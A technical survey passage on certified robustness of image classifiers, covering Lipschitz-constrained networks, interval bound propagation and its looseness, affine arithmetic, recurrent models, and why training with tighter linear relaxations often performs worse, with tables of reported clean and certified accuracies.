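In principle, this still allows a wide range of functions. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with norm-limited layers and sorting activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues note that this result is for ℓ∞ and does not directly extend to ℓ2, and that such results exist only for networks with a single output. They also describe a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual connections, which add a layer's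 input to its output. So the restriction on ReLUs applies to plain stacks of layers.

Sorting only pairs can require many layers. In their work on Boolean functions, Zhang and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks need depth proportional to the number of inputs to represent certain functions under ℓ∞. Standard attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the constraint excludes it too. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

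Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits a network's capacity to produce large margins on all training images at once. They prove that the average margin loss on the training set is at least the network's error rate minus a term that shrinks as the Lipschitz constant does. This suggests that these networks underfit the data, but it does not show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

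In response, they designed a loss that gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. The loss of Singla and colleagues, which rewards a larger margin on every correctly classified image, reached 0.275 with a wider spread.

Ordinary convolutions can do nearly as well as exactly orthogonal layers. Lai and colleagues compared several kinds of convolutional layer in the same general architecture, with the same loss and extra training images. On CIFAR-10, BRONet's orthogonal layers gave 87.2% clean and 78.3% certified accuracy, while ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their estimated norms gave 86.7% and 78.1%. Two other orthogonal constructions, LOT and Cholesky, did worse, although memory limits forced them to use fewer layers. Training seems able to remove most of the slack in the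 Lipschitz bound even when the layers' design allows it. Hu and colleagues also note that several layer types that only limit the norm are nearly orthogonal after training.

### The ℓ2 record

LipNeXt set the record for deterministic certification under ℓ2 in January 2026. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. LiResNet is an earlier residual network that penalises norms estimated by power iteration. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

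| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% / 69.8% | 40.9% / 26.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million (75 on Tiny ImageNet) | no | 81.6% / 70.6% | 41.2% / 29.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% / 71.2% | 42.5% / 32.0% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% / 73.2% | 45.5% / 35.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 87.0% / 78.1% | not reported |
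| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% / 78.3% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% / 79.2% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% / 81.7% | not reported |

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 30 points above BCP's from 2020, but the tighter bound accounts for only part of the increase. Adding four million generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 8.3 points, while the three networks of similar size trained without extra images differ by at most 1.4 points. The architecture seems to matter more on Tiny ImageNet, where the smallest LipNeXt has fewer parameters than BRONet but 3.0 points higher certified accuracy.

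The benefit of a larger model also depends on the amount of training data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters on the original data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting. They added the generated images to correct this. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires adding more data than the last.

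The comparison on ImageNet, at the same radius, is harder to read because the best networks differ in both size and data:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
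| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters as BRONet, yet its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with generated images. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At a radius of 1, where certification is much harder, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

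The BRONet paper measures how much different changes contributed to its gain over LiResNet on ImageNet. The new loss added 1.3 points of certified accuracy, a change to the pooling layer added 0.5, and the orthogonal layers added another 0.5.

The ranking also depends on the radius. Among networks trained without extra images, AOL, a 2022 network with 136 million parameters, still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255. It certifies 49.0%, against 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt and 43.3% for the larger, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Its training loss includes a temperature, which is one way to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

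### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant as one control

The loss function takes the logits divided by the temperature τ. Training a network with Lipschitz constant 1 at temperature τ is equivalent to training one with constant 1/τ at temperature 1. Rescaling a trained network does not change its certified radii, but during training the scale determines which images influence the weights most.

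The last column below gives the two-class gradient weight, 1/(1 + e^m), of an image that the spherical bound certifies at exactly 36/255. The margin m of such an image is √2 × L × 36/255. The accuracies are from *LiST*, which reports experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several fixed values of L.

| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 0.45 |
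| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 0.31 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 0.04 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 0.002 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | almost 0 |

With a large L, even images close to the decision boundary have a large margin and a low loss. Correctly classified images then have little effect on training, which concentrates on the misclassified ones. This raises clean accuracy but leaves certified radii small. With a small L, even images far from the boundary still affect the weight updates. This favours robustness up to a point, but at L = 1 both clean and certified accuracy are lower than at L = 4. Between 4 and 128, each increase in L raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy.

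*LiST* chooses L automatically based on calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides L by that temperature, so L falls when the network is overconfident and rises when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

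The resulting network had 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy, although another experiment in the paper gives only about 25% certified accuracy at the same L. Either way, certified accuracy was low despite good calibration. To make the network more robust, the method subtracts a fixed offset from the true class's logit during training, which requires a larger margin. An offset of 3 gave 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy, close to the result for a fixed L of 4, and the network stayed well calibrated.

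## Interval boxes and how training makes them tight

Orthogonal layers keep the outer bound on an ℓ2 ball fairly tight as it passes through a network. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the input set is a box, and interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a new box containing the possible values after every layer. On most networks, these boxes quickly become far larger than the sets of values they contain. Training a network with IBP makes its boxes nearly exact, but does so by restricting the weights.

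### The rules for one layer

IBP describes a box by a centre c and a half-width r for each neuron. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

new centre = Wc + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The formula is the interval rule that BCP also uses, written for a whole layer. A neuron reaches its upper limit when the inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to both limits. For example, a range from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

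These rules use only linear maps and maxima, as a ReLU network does, so training can follow their gradients directly, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues say that IBP training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, because each batch needs one pass for the lower limits and another for the upper limits.

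### Where the slack comes from

Each rule is exact for a single neuron. The slack arises because a box contains every combination of its neurons' values, including combinations that no input produces.

A layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) computes the sum and difference of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each output ranges from −2 to 2, but the outputs cannot both be 2, because x₁ would have to be 2. The possible output pairs form a square standing on one corner, and the box around it has twice its area. Applying the same layer again gives a first output of (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which has a half-width of 2. IBP gives a half-width of 4 because it starts from the box, which includes the impossible point (2, 2).

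| Rows of the layer, applied twice | Rows of the product | Exact half-width | IBP half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The bound is tight for the second network because all its weights have the same sign, but its IBP box is no smaller than the first network's. The slack disappeared because the real output now varies as much as IBP allows. The second network has also lost information, since both outputs are 2x₁ + 2x₂, whereas the first network keeps the two inputs separate.

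Mao and colleagues state the general rule for a network of linear layers without ReLUs. For two layers and a radius of ε, the exact half-widths are ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|, and IBP's are ε times the row sums of |W₂||W₁|. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel as they can in the exact formula.

Putting a box around the final margins adds no slack to the proof, because a classifier is right on the whole perturbation set exactly when the smallest box around its margins contains only positive values. All of IBP's slack comes from the boxes computed earlier in the network.

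### How fast the boxes grow

In a network with random weights, an input affects an output through each of the n hidden neurons in between. These n contributions have random signs, so their sum grows only like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For two linear layers with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues calculate that the exact half-width is on average about √(π/(2n)) times IBP's. For n = 500, the ratio is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. With a ReLU in between, about half of the hidden neurons are off, so the ratio is about √2 times as high.

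The ratio falls exponentially with depth. In a network of six linear layers, each 500 neurons wide, it is at most 0.056³, or less than 0.0002. Making the initial weights smaller does not raise the ratio, because both boxes shrink by the same factor. Shi and colleagues' initialisation stops the boxes growing from layer to layer, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.

Orthogonal layers work well with ℓ2 balls but poorly with boxes. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, show that each random orthogonal layer with n neurons widens an IBP box by a factor of about √(2n/π). After three layers of 500 neurons, the IBP box is about 5,700 times as wide as the input box. The smallest box around the true outputs is only 18 times as wide as the input box, however many layers there are, because a sequence of rotations is itself a rotation. Numerical analysts,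 who encounter the same growth when computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, call it the wrapping effect.

*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019), an early attempt to tighten interval bounds, derives them for a block of two linear layers and the ReLU between them, instead of after each layer. For random weights, IBP's expected bounds become arbitrarily loose compared with these block bounds as the number of hidden neurons grows.

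### Networks on which IBP is exact

A network is propagation invariant if IBP gives the smallest possible box for every input box. In a network of two linear layers, each hidden neuron provides a path from an input to an output, and the path's strength is the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues show that such a network is propagation invariant if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have strengths of opposite sign. In the worked example with the minus sign, the second input reaches the first output through two paths with strengths 1 and −1. These cancel in the real network, but IBP adds their absolute values.

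Layers with only non-negative weights meet the condition, as do some with mixed signs, but the restriction is still severe. If none of the weights are zero, the four signs with which any two inputs affect any two outputs must have a positive product, so three of them determine the fourth. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. Two outputs must then move in the same direction whichever input changes, or in opposite directions whichever input changes, so the network cannot output both the sum and the difference of two inputs.

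Zero weights can make IBP exact. For example, if the first layer copies its two inputs and the second has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), only one path between each input and output has non-zero strength. But this network uses its first layer only for copying. The condition for exactness becomes stricter with more layers because it must hold across more paths.

Few networks fully meet the condition. Mao and colleagues measure how close a network comes to meeting it by its propagation tightness, which is the optimal half-width divided by the IBP half-width. This ratio is ½ for the first network in the table and 1 for the second. Finding the optimal box of a ReLU network takes too much computation, so they calculate the ratio for an extremely small box around each input, where every ReLU keeps its state and the network is linear.

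On a small MNIST network, this shortcut differed from exact calculations by at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it overestimated the propagation tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

### What interval training does to the weights

The certified loss rises with the IBP half-widths. Training can reduce these half-widths by making the network's real output vary less or by removing paths that cancel. For linear networks in which propagation tightness is the same for every input and output, Mao and colleagues prove that a small training step that narrows the gap between the certified and clean losses does not lower propagation tightness. The proof also assumes that a change in the weights has a much smaller relative effect on the exact box than on the IBP box. If the exact box is at most twice as wide as the input box, a ninth of the relative effect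 on the IBP box is small enough. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the measurements on trained networks are stronger evidence than the theorem.

In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) study a network with one hidden ReLU layer and two classes. They prove that if the radius is small enough and the layer wide enough, IBP training will very probably reach a point where IBP certifies every training input. IBP then misses no robust training input, although its bounds on the margins may still be loose. The proof gives no guarantee above a certain radius, however wide the layer is. That radius is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs, so the theorem has little bearing on training on 60,000 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3.

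The table gives Mao and colleagues' measurements for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT trains with bounds tighter than interval bounds, and IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. SABR trains on the interval bounds of a small box inside the perturbation set. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

| Training | Propagation tightness, 2/255 | Clean / certified, 2/255 | Propagation tightness, 8/255 | Clean / certified, 8/255 |
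|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / not given | 0.007 | 69.3% / not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

IBP's boxes are about 1,000 times too wide on the PGD-trained network at 2/255, but only 1.25 times too wide on the IBP-trained one. Clean accuracy falls as propagation tightness rises at both radii, but the pattern for certified accuracy depends on the radius. IBP has the lowest of the four reported certified accuracies at 2/255, while IBP and SABR have the two highest at 8/255.

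A three-layer network showed the same change as the training radius increased from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP and SABR, propagation tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, but with PGD training it hardly changed. Up to a radius of 0.005, the restriction on the weights lowered both clean and certified accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, the restriction allowed enough additional proofs to raise certified accuracy.

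### Wider networks and deeper networks

After training, wide networks are better for IBP than narrow ones, even though random wide layers make boxes looser. Suppose images vary in only k directions, so that a layer with k neurons can store them and the next layer can reconstruct them without error. For k = 100 randomly chosen directions and many more pixels, Mao and colleagues calculate that the smallest box around the reconstruction is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box about 64 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input can copy every value without widening the box.

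Their experiments are consistent with this. When they widened the six hidden layers of a fully connected MNIST network from 100 to 400 neurons, clean accuracy after IBP training at a radius of 0.1 rose from 85.70% to 90.31%, and certified accuracy rose from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though the boxes became looser. Propagation tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

The gains were much smaller for the seven-layer convolutional network that most papers use. Doubling its width on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18%. At 8/255, it lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98% in Mao and colleagues' table, although they write that extra width helped in every setting.

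The benefit of adding layers ended much sooner. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers, even though more layers should make the training images easier to fit. Propagation tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more to keep their boxes usable.

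### Why the best networks can have the loosest boxes

CTBENCH extended the comparison to six certified training methods with carefully tuned settings. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower propagation tightness. The best networks had values close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, all methods produced much higher values, and the relation was unclear because some networks with similar propagation tightness had very different certified accuracies.

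This does not contradict the results for BCP and local Lipschitz bounds, where removing slack improved both clean and certified accuracy. BCP and the local bounds are methods that bound a given network more tightly, whereas propagation tightness compares networks under the same bounding method. A high value means that the network's weights rarely cancel, so the network is heavily restricted.

A network with loose IBP boxes can still have high certified accuracy because a stronger verifier produces the final proof. CTBENCH certified the same CIFAR-10 networks, trained for 2/255, with three verifiers:

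| Training | Clean | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

On the IBP-trained network, branch and bound certifies less than two percentage points more images than IBP does. MTL-IBP combines an interval loss with an adversarial one. IBP certifies almost none of the images on the resulting network, but branch and bound certifies more than on any other network in the table. Making IBP exact would have restricted that network for no benefit.

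The restriction can't be dropped altogether, since the same verifier certified none of the PGD-trained network's first ten test images within its time limit. Mao and colleagues conclude that the best amount of restriction depends on the radius, and that reducing it carelessly is riskier at large radii. They compared six methods per setting, and these methods differ in more than propagation tightness.

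### Neurons that stay off

Interval training also tightens its boxes by switching neurons off, which Shi and colleagues regarded as harmful. To test whether better methods keep more neurons in use, CTBENCH measured the share of neurons that are on for an unperturbed image. In ordinary networks, the share was 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10.

The result depended on the radius. On MNIST at 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP and TAPS, which uses intervals for the first part of a network and an adversarial search for the rest, left more neurons inactive than IBP did but still had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, a harder task, they kept more neurons active than IBP. An advanced form of adversarial training behaved in the same way. Inactive neurons are therefore not in themselves a sign of damage, and keeping neurons active seems to help when the task needs them. On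 CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did.

CTBENCH also counted unstable neurons, which are on for some allowed perturbations and off for others. Sampling 50 perturbations of each image gives a lower limit on their share, and IBP gives an upper limit. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the limits were 0.97% and 1.26% for the IBP-trained network, and 1.53% and 3.42% for the MTL-IBP one. Even the MTL-IBP network, which IBP can hardly certify, is therefore almost linear within the perturbation set. Most of IBP's slack there probably comes from dependencies that it ignores in the linear layers, which a better verifier can recover, and branch and bound has few neurons left to split.

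### Arithmetic that keeps the dependencies

Krukowski and colleagues adapted two older techniques that track how neurons depend on one another. One of them, affine arithmetic, stores each neuron as a linear function of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Take A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately, which puts their sum between −5 and 9. Affine arithmetic adds the coefficients first, which leaves 2 + z, so the sum lies between 1 and 3. Its bounds are exact for any number of linear layers, including the two-layer worked example, where it gives the half-width of 2.

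ReLUs that can be either on or off still loosen the bounds. Affine arithmetic replaces such a ReLU with a linear function plus a new variable for the error. For an input t between −1 and 1, the formula that Krukowski and colleagues recommend gives 0.375 + 0.25t, with an error of up to 0.375 either way. This allows outputs from −0.25 to 1, while IBP gives the exact range of 0 to 1. Affine arithmetic is looser than IBP at this neuron, but it gains tightness in later layers because it keeps part of the dependence on t.

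Doubleton arithmetic stores a set as a centre plus two transformed boxes. One box represents the linear dependence on the input, and the other collects the errors in its own rotated coordinates. The bounds were nearly identical to those of affine arithmetic, but the amount of computation grows with the cube of the widest layer's size. The method was too slow even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

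Krukowski and colleagues compared the widths of the bounds on class probabilities at points close to the decision boundary. Their reference was the smallest box around the outputs for 1,000 random perturbations, which can't be wider than the true output box. On ordinarily trained networks, IBP's intervals soon reached a width of 1, the full range of a probability. Affine arithmetic's bounds stayed close to the reference on medium and large MNIST networks.

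Affine arithmetic had a smaller advantage over interval boxes on IBP-trained networks. In a test on small images of digits, the difference between the methods shrank as the IBP training radius grew, as expected if training had already removed most of the cancellation that affine arithmetic can use. These comparisons used fixed networks, so they show how loose the boxes are, not how well a network would train with affine bounds.

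### Recurrent models

A network that reads a text word by word applies a similar update at every step, so even a little slack per step can compound over thousands of words. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines when this happens. In some recent models, such as Mamba, the update multiplies each value in the model's memory by its own number between 0 and 1 and then adds new input. No cancellation can occur between steps because the values do not mix and no multiplier is negative. Repeating the update therefore adds no slack to IBP's bounds beyond what comes from computing the multipliers and the new inputs.

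They measured how much more margin IBP loses than the network's true sensitivity implies, which is roughly the inverse of propagation tightness. Across ten small models of this type, trained on film reviews without certification in mind, IBP overestimated the lost margin by a factor of 508 to 178,000. This factor hardly grew with the length of the text. Increasing the added context from 256 to 4,096 words multiplied it by 0.69 to 1.06. After certified training, IBP overestimated the lost margin by a factor of 1.65 to 2.01, so here too training removed most of the overestimate.

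Other models rotate their memory at each step, which can make the boxes grow without limit. Xie and Alanwar give an example with the matrix 0.6 × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]. It rotates every vector by 45 degrees and shortens it by 15%, so the effect of old inputs fades over time. But the absolute values in each row add up to 1.2, so the IBP box grows by 20% per step. If each new input can vary by ε, the true memory stays within 4.7ε of zero, but the box's half-width exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps.

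Discs do not have this problem, because a rotated disc is still a disc. On two trained models with rotating memories, IBP's bounds were useless even without added context. Using the same weights but discs for the memory, Xie and Alanwar certified 89% and 93.5% of the test documents after an unlimited amount of context, but only for perturbations of 10⁻⁸ in the numbers that represent each word.

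## Why training with tighter linear relaxations often gives worse results

Linear relaxations give much tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks because they keep many of the dependencies between neurons that interval boxes discard. Yet at large ℓ∞ radii, training with IBP usually produces the better network, even though tighter bounds would be expected to reduce accuracy less. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training.

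### How the relaxations treat a ReLU

A ReLU that is on or off over the whole perturbation set is already linear and needs no relaxation. The methods differ in how they treat an unstable ReLU, whose input x ranges from a negative lower limit l to a positive upper limit u. With λ = u/(u − l), they enclose its output as follows:

| Relaxation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP and hBox | 0 | u |
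| DeepZ | λx | λ(x − l) |
| CROWN | 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise x | λ(x − l) |

DeepZ and CAP are the same relaxation, as are CROWN and DeepPoly. CROWN picks whichever lower bound leaves the smaller area between its upper and lower lines. hBox uses IBP's bounds for unstable ReLUs but keeps the exact linear formulas everywhere else, which makes it strictly tighter than IBP.

All these methods except IBP work backwards from the margin to the pixels, as CAP does. At each layer, they replace each neuron with its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and with its upper bound if it is negative.

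Jovanović and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden neurons are ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), and one output is their sum. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so λ is ½.

| Method | Range of the sum |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 2 |
| IBP and hBox | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN | 0 to 3 |

DeepZ has a tighter upper bound than IBP but a looser lower bound, because its lower line drops below zero. So neither method is strictly tighter than the other.

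The tightest relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle between 0, x and CROWN's upper line. It has no closed-form solution, so it requires a linear program for every neuron. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which it was 34 to 1,523 times slower than DeepZ's relaxation, and a test that used 10,000 processor cores on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

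### CROWN-IBP

Even CROWN takes a lot of computation to train with. Like CAP, it needs bounds on every hidden neuron, and it runs a separate backward calculation for each one. For a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes about L × n times as much computation as an ordinary pass.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this computation in CROWN-IBP by finding the hidden neurons' limits with intervals. They run CROWN's backward calculation only for the margins, so the added computation grows with the number of classes instead of the number of neurons. On a four-layer MNIST network, CAP took 8 times as long as CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory, even with the random projections that speed it up.

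The full training method uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

Neither bound exceeds the true worst margin, so their average doesn't either, and the certified loss remains sound. Zhang and colleagues usually lower β from 1 to 0 while they raise the radius. Training then relies on the tighter bound early, when interval bounds are loosest, and ends with pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they keep β at 1 throughout.

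On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with half the weight on the clean loss at the end of training, this combination raised clean accuracy from 97.88% with pure IBP to 98.18%, and certified accuracy from 91.53% to 92.98%. The paradox concerns training with a single relaxation from start to finish, so the CROWN-IBP results below are for β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

### The paradox on MNIST

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by using each relaxation to certify the same ordinarily trained convolutional network at radii from 0 to 0.07. They then plotted certified accuracy against radius and took the area under the curve. CROWN's area was 3.36, which is an average certified accuracy of 48% over these radii, and IBP's was 0.73, an average of about 10%.

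They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation that had trained it. These are the results at a radius of 0.3:

| Relaxation | Tightness on the fixed network | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
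| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% |

IBP is the loosest relaxation and has the highest accuracy on all three measures. The tightness ranking varies little between networks. Across eight networks, CROWN was always the tightest, DeepZ the second tightest and IBP the loosest, although hBox was tighter than CROWN-IBP on three of them.

The drop in certified accuracy overstates how much robustness networks lose when trained with tighter relaxations. The DeepZ-trained network withstood attacks on 2.7 percentage points fewer images than the IBP-trained network, but DeepZ certified 17.0 points fewer. CROWN could certify 74.0% of the images on the DeepZ-trained network. This figure assumes that the paper's table swapped the headings for CROWN and DeepZ, as a comparison with its main results suggests.

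Training also changes which bound is tighter. Zhang and colleagues certified an IBP-trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. IBP certified 89.3% of the images, while the nominally tighter relaxations, CROWN and CAP, certified 34.7% and 2.2% because their bounds were much looser than IBP's on this network.

The paradox depends strongly on the radius. The cells below give clean and certified accuracy for a five-layer fully connected MNIST network from the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues:

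| Training | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 94.8% / 89.5% | 92.6% / 82.4% | 88.7% / 74.0% |
| DeepZ | 98.3% / 92.5% | 95.0% / 85.1% | 87.4% / 64.2% |
| CROWN | 98.6% / 91.6% | 93.0% / 80.6% | 84.9% / 57.3% |

DeepZ is better than IBP on both measures at the two smaller radii and worse on both at a radius of 0.3. CROWN loses its lead over IBP in certified accuracy at a smaller radius, 0.2.

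IBP also had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers at 8/255. The one exception at a large radius was a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% at 0.3 and IBP certified 40.4%. That difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds, since ten IBP runs ranged from 38.8% to 45.0% and averaged 41.5%. The gap in clean accuracy was larger, at 69.6% for CROWN-IBP and 54.8% for IBP.

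### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter relaxation cannot have a lower best certified accuracy than a looser one. With the weights that let the looser relaxation certify the most images, the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many, and its own best weights certify no fewer.

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave 83.7% instead of 86.8%. Weights with at least 86.8% certified accuracy under hBox therefore exist, because the IBP-trained network has them, but training with hBox did not find them. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient-based optimisation is at fault.

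This conclusion is less secure for DeepZ and CROWN. Neither is strictly tighter than IBP, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also compares the best possible weights on a given set of images, while researchers train the network on one set and test it on another. A relaxation could reach a lower training loss and still do worse on new images.

### Jumps in the loss

One possible obstacle is a loss that jumps when a weight changes slightly. Jovanović and colleagues show this with a network that has one adjustable weight, w. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x + w). One output is the first neuron plus 1, and the other is the second neuron minus the first.

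For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible value of the first output is 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses 0 as the lower bound of the ReLU, and its lower bound on the output is exactly 1. When w is positive, CROWN uses x + w instead, and its bound on the output becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero. Its gradient with respect to w is 0 for negative w and 1 for positive w, so neither gradient reflects the drop.

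hBox has a jump in the second output, whose true value is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats them as independent, and its lower bound is −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs are always on, hBox sees that they cancel, and the bound jumps to the exact value of 0. IBP's bound stays at −2. hBox is tighter, but following its gradient below w = 1 leads away from the improvement.

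IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. As the lower input limit l approaches 0, λ approaches 1 and both of DeepZ's lines approach x, which is the exact output of a ReLU that is always on. As u approaches 0, λ and both lines approach 0. In the example, DeepZ's lower bound on the first output is (1 + w²)/2, which is a smooth curve.

Larger networks have more places where such jumps can occur. Jovanović and colleagues looked for them by evaluating the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction during training. The hBox loss had many jumps early on, while ReLUs were still changing between stable and unstable, and the CROWN loss had more later. By the end of training, the hBox and CROWN networks had few jumps under their own relaxations but still performed poorly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest the damage had happened earlier in training.

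Their learning-rate tests give some independent support. Halving the learning rate raised hBox's certified accuracy on the convolutional network from 83.7% to 85.9%, and doubling it lowered the accuracy to 69.0%, while IBP stayed between 85.7% and 86.8%. A loss surface that is difficult to follow would make hBox this sensitive to the learning rate, though each result comes from a single run. The ranking of methods also varied between tests. With the doubled learning rate on the fully connected network, CROWN-IBP certified 70.3% and IBP only 61.1%.

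### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ has a continuous loss but did no better than CROWN on the convolutional network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to a property they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and work out how complicated the final bounds become as functions of δ.

IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ, however deep the network is. With DeepZ, the slope λ = u/(u − l) is a ratio of two linear functions, and multiplying it by the neuron's input gives a ratio of degree 2. The next linear layer adds M such ratios, one for each neuron. Putting them over a common denominator can multiply the degree by M. Every further ReLU layer can triple the degree, because its slope alone has twice the degree of its input, and the linear layer after it multiplies the degree by M again. With B further pairs of layers, the degree can reach

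2 × 3^B × M^(B+1)

CROWN has the same maximum degree as DeepZ because it uses the same upper line. CROWN-IBP takes its slopes from interval bounds, which stay linear in δ, so each ReLU adds 1 to the degree instead of tripling it. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the maximum degree is 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, and 1 for IBP and hBox.

A function of high degree can have many local minima in which training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues show this with DeepZ on a small network, where IBP reaches a better value despite being looser. They chose this network from several random ones because it illustrated the problem best, so the example does not show how common the problem is. The degrees are also worst-case limits, and a function of high degree can still be nearly linear over one training step.

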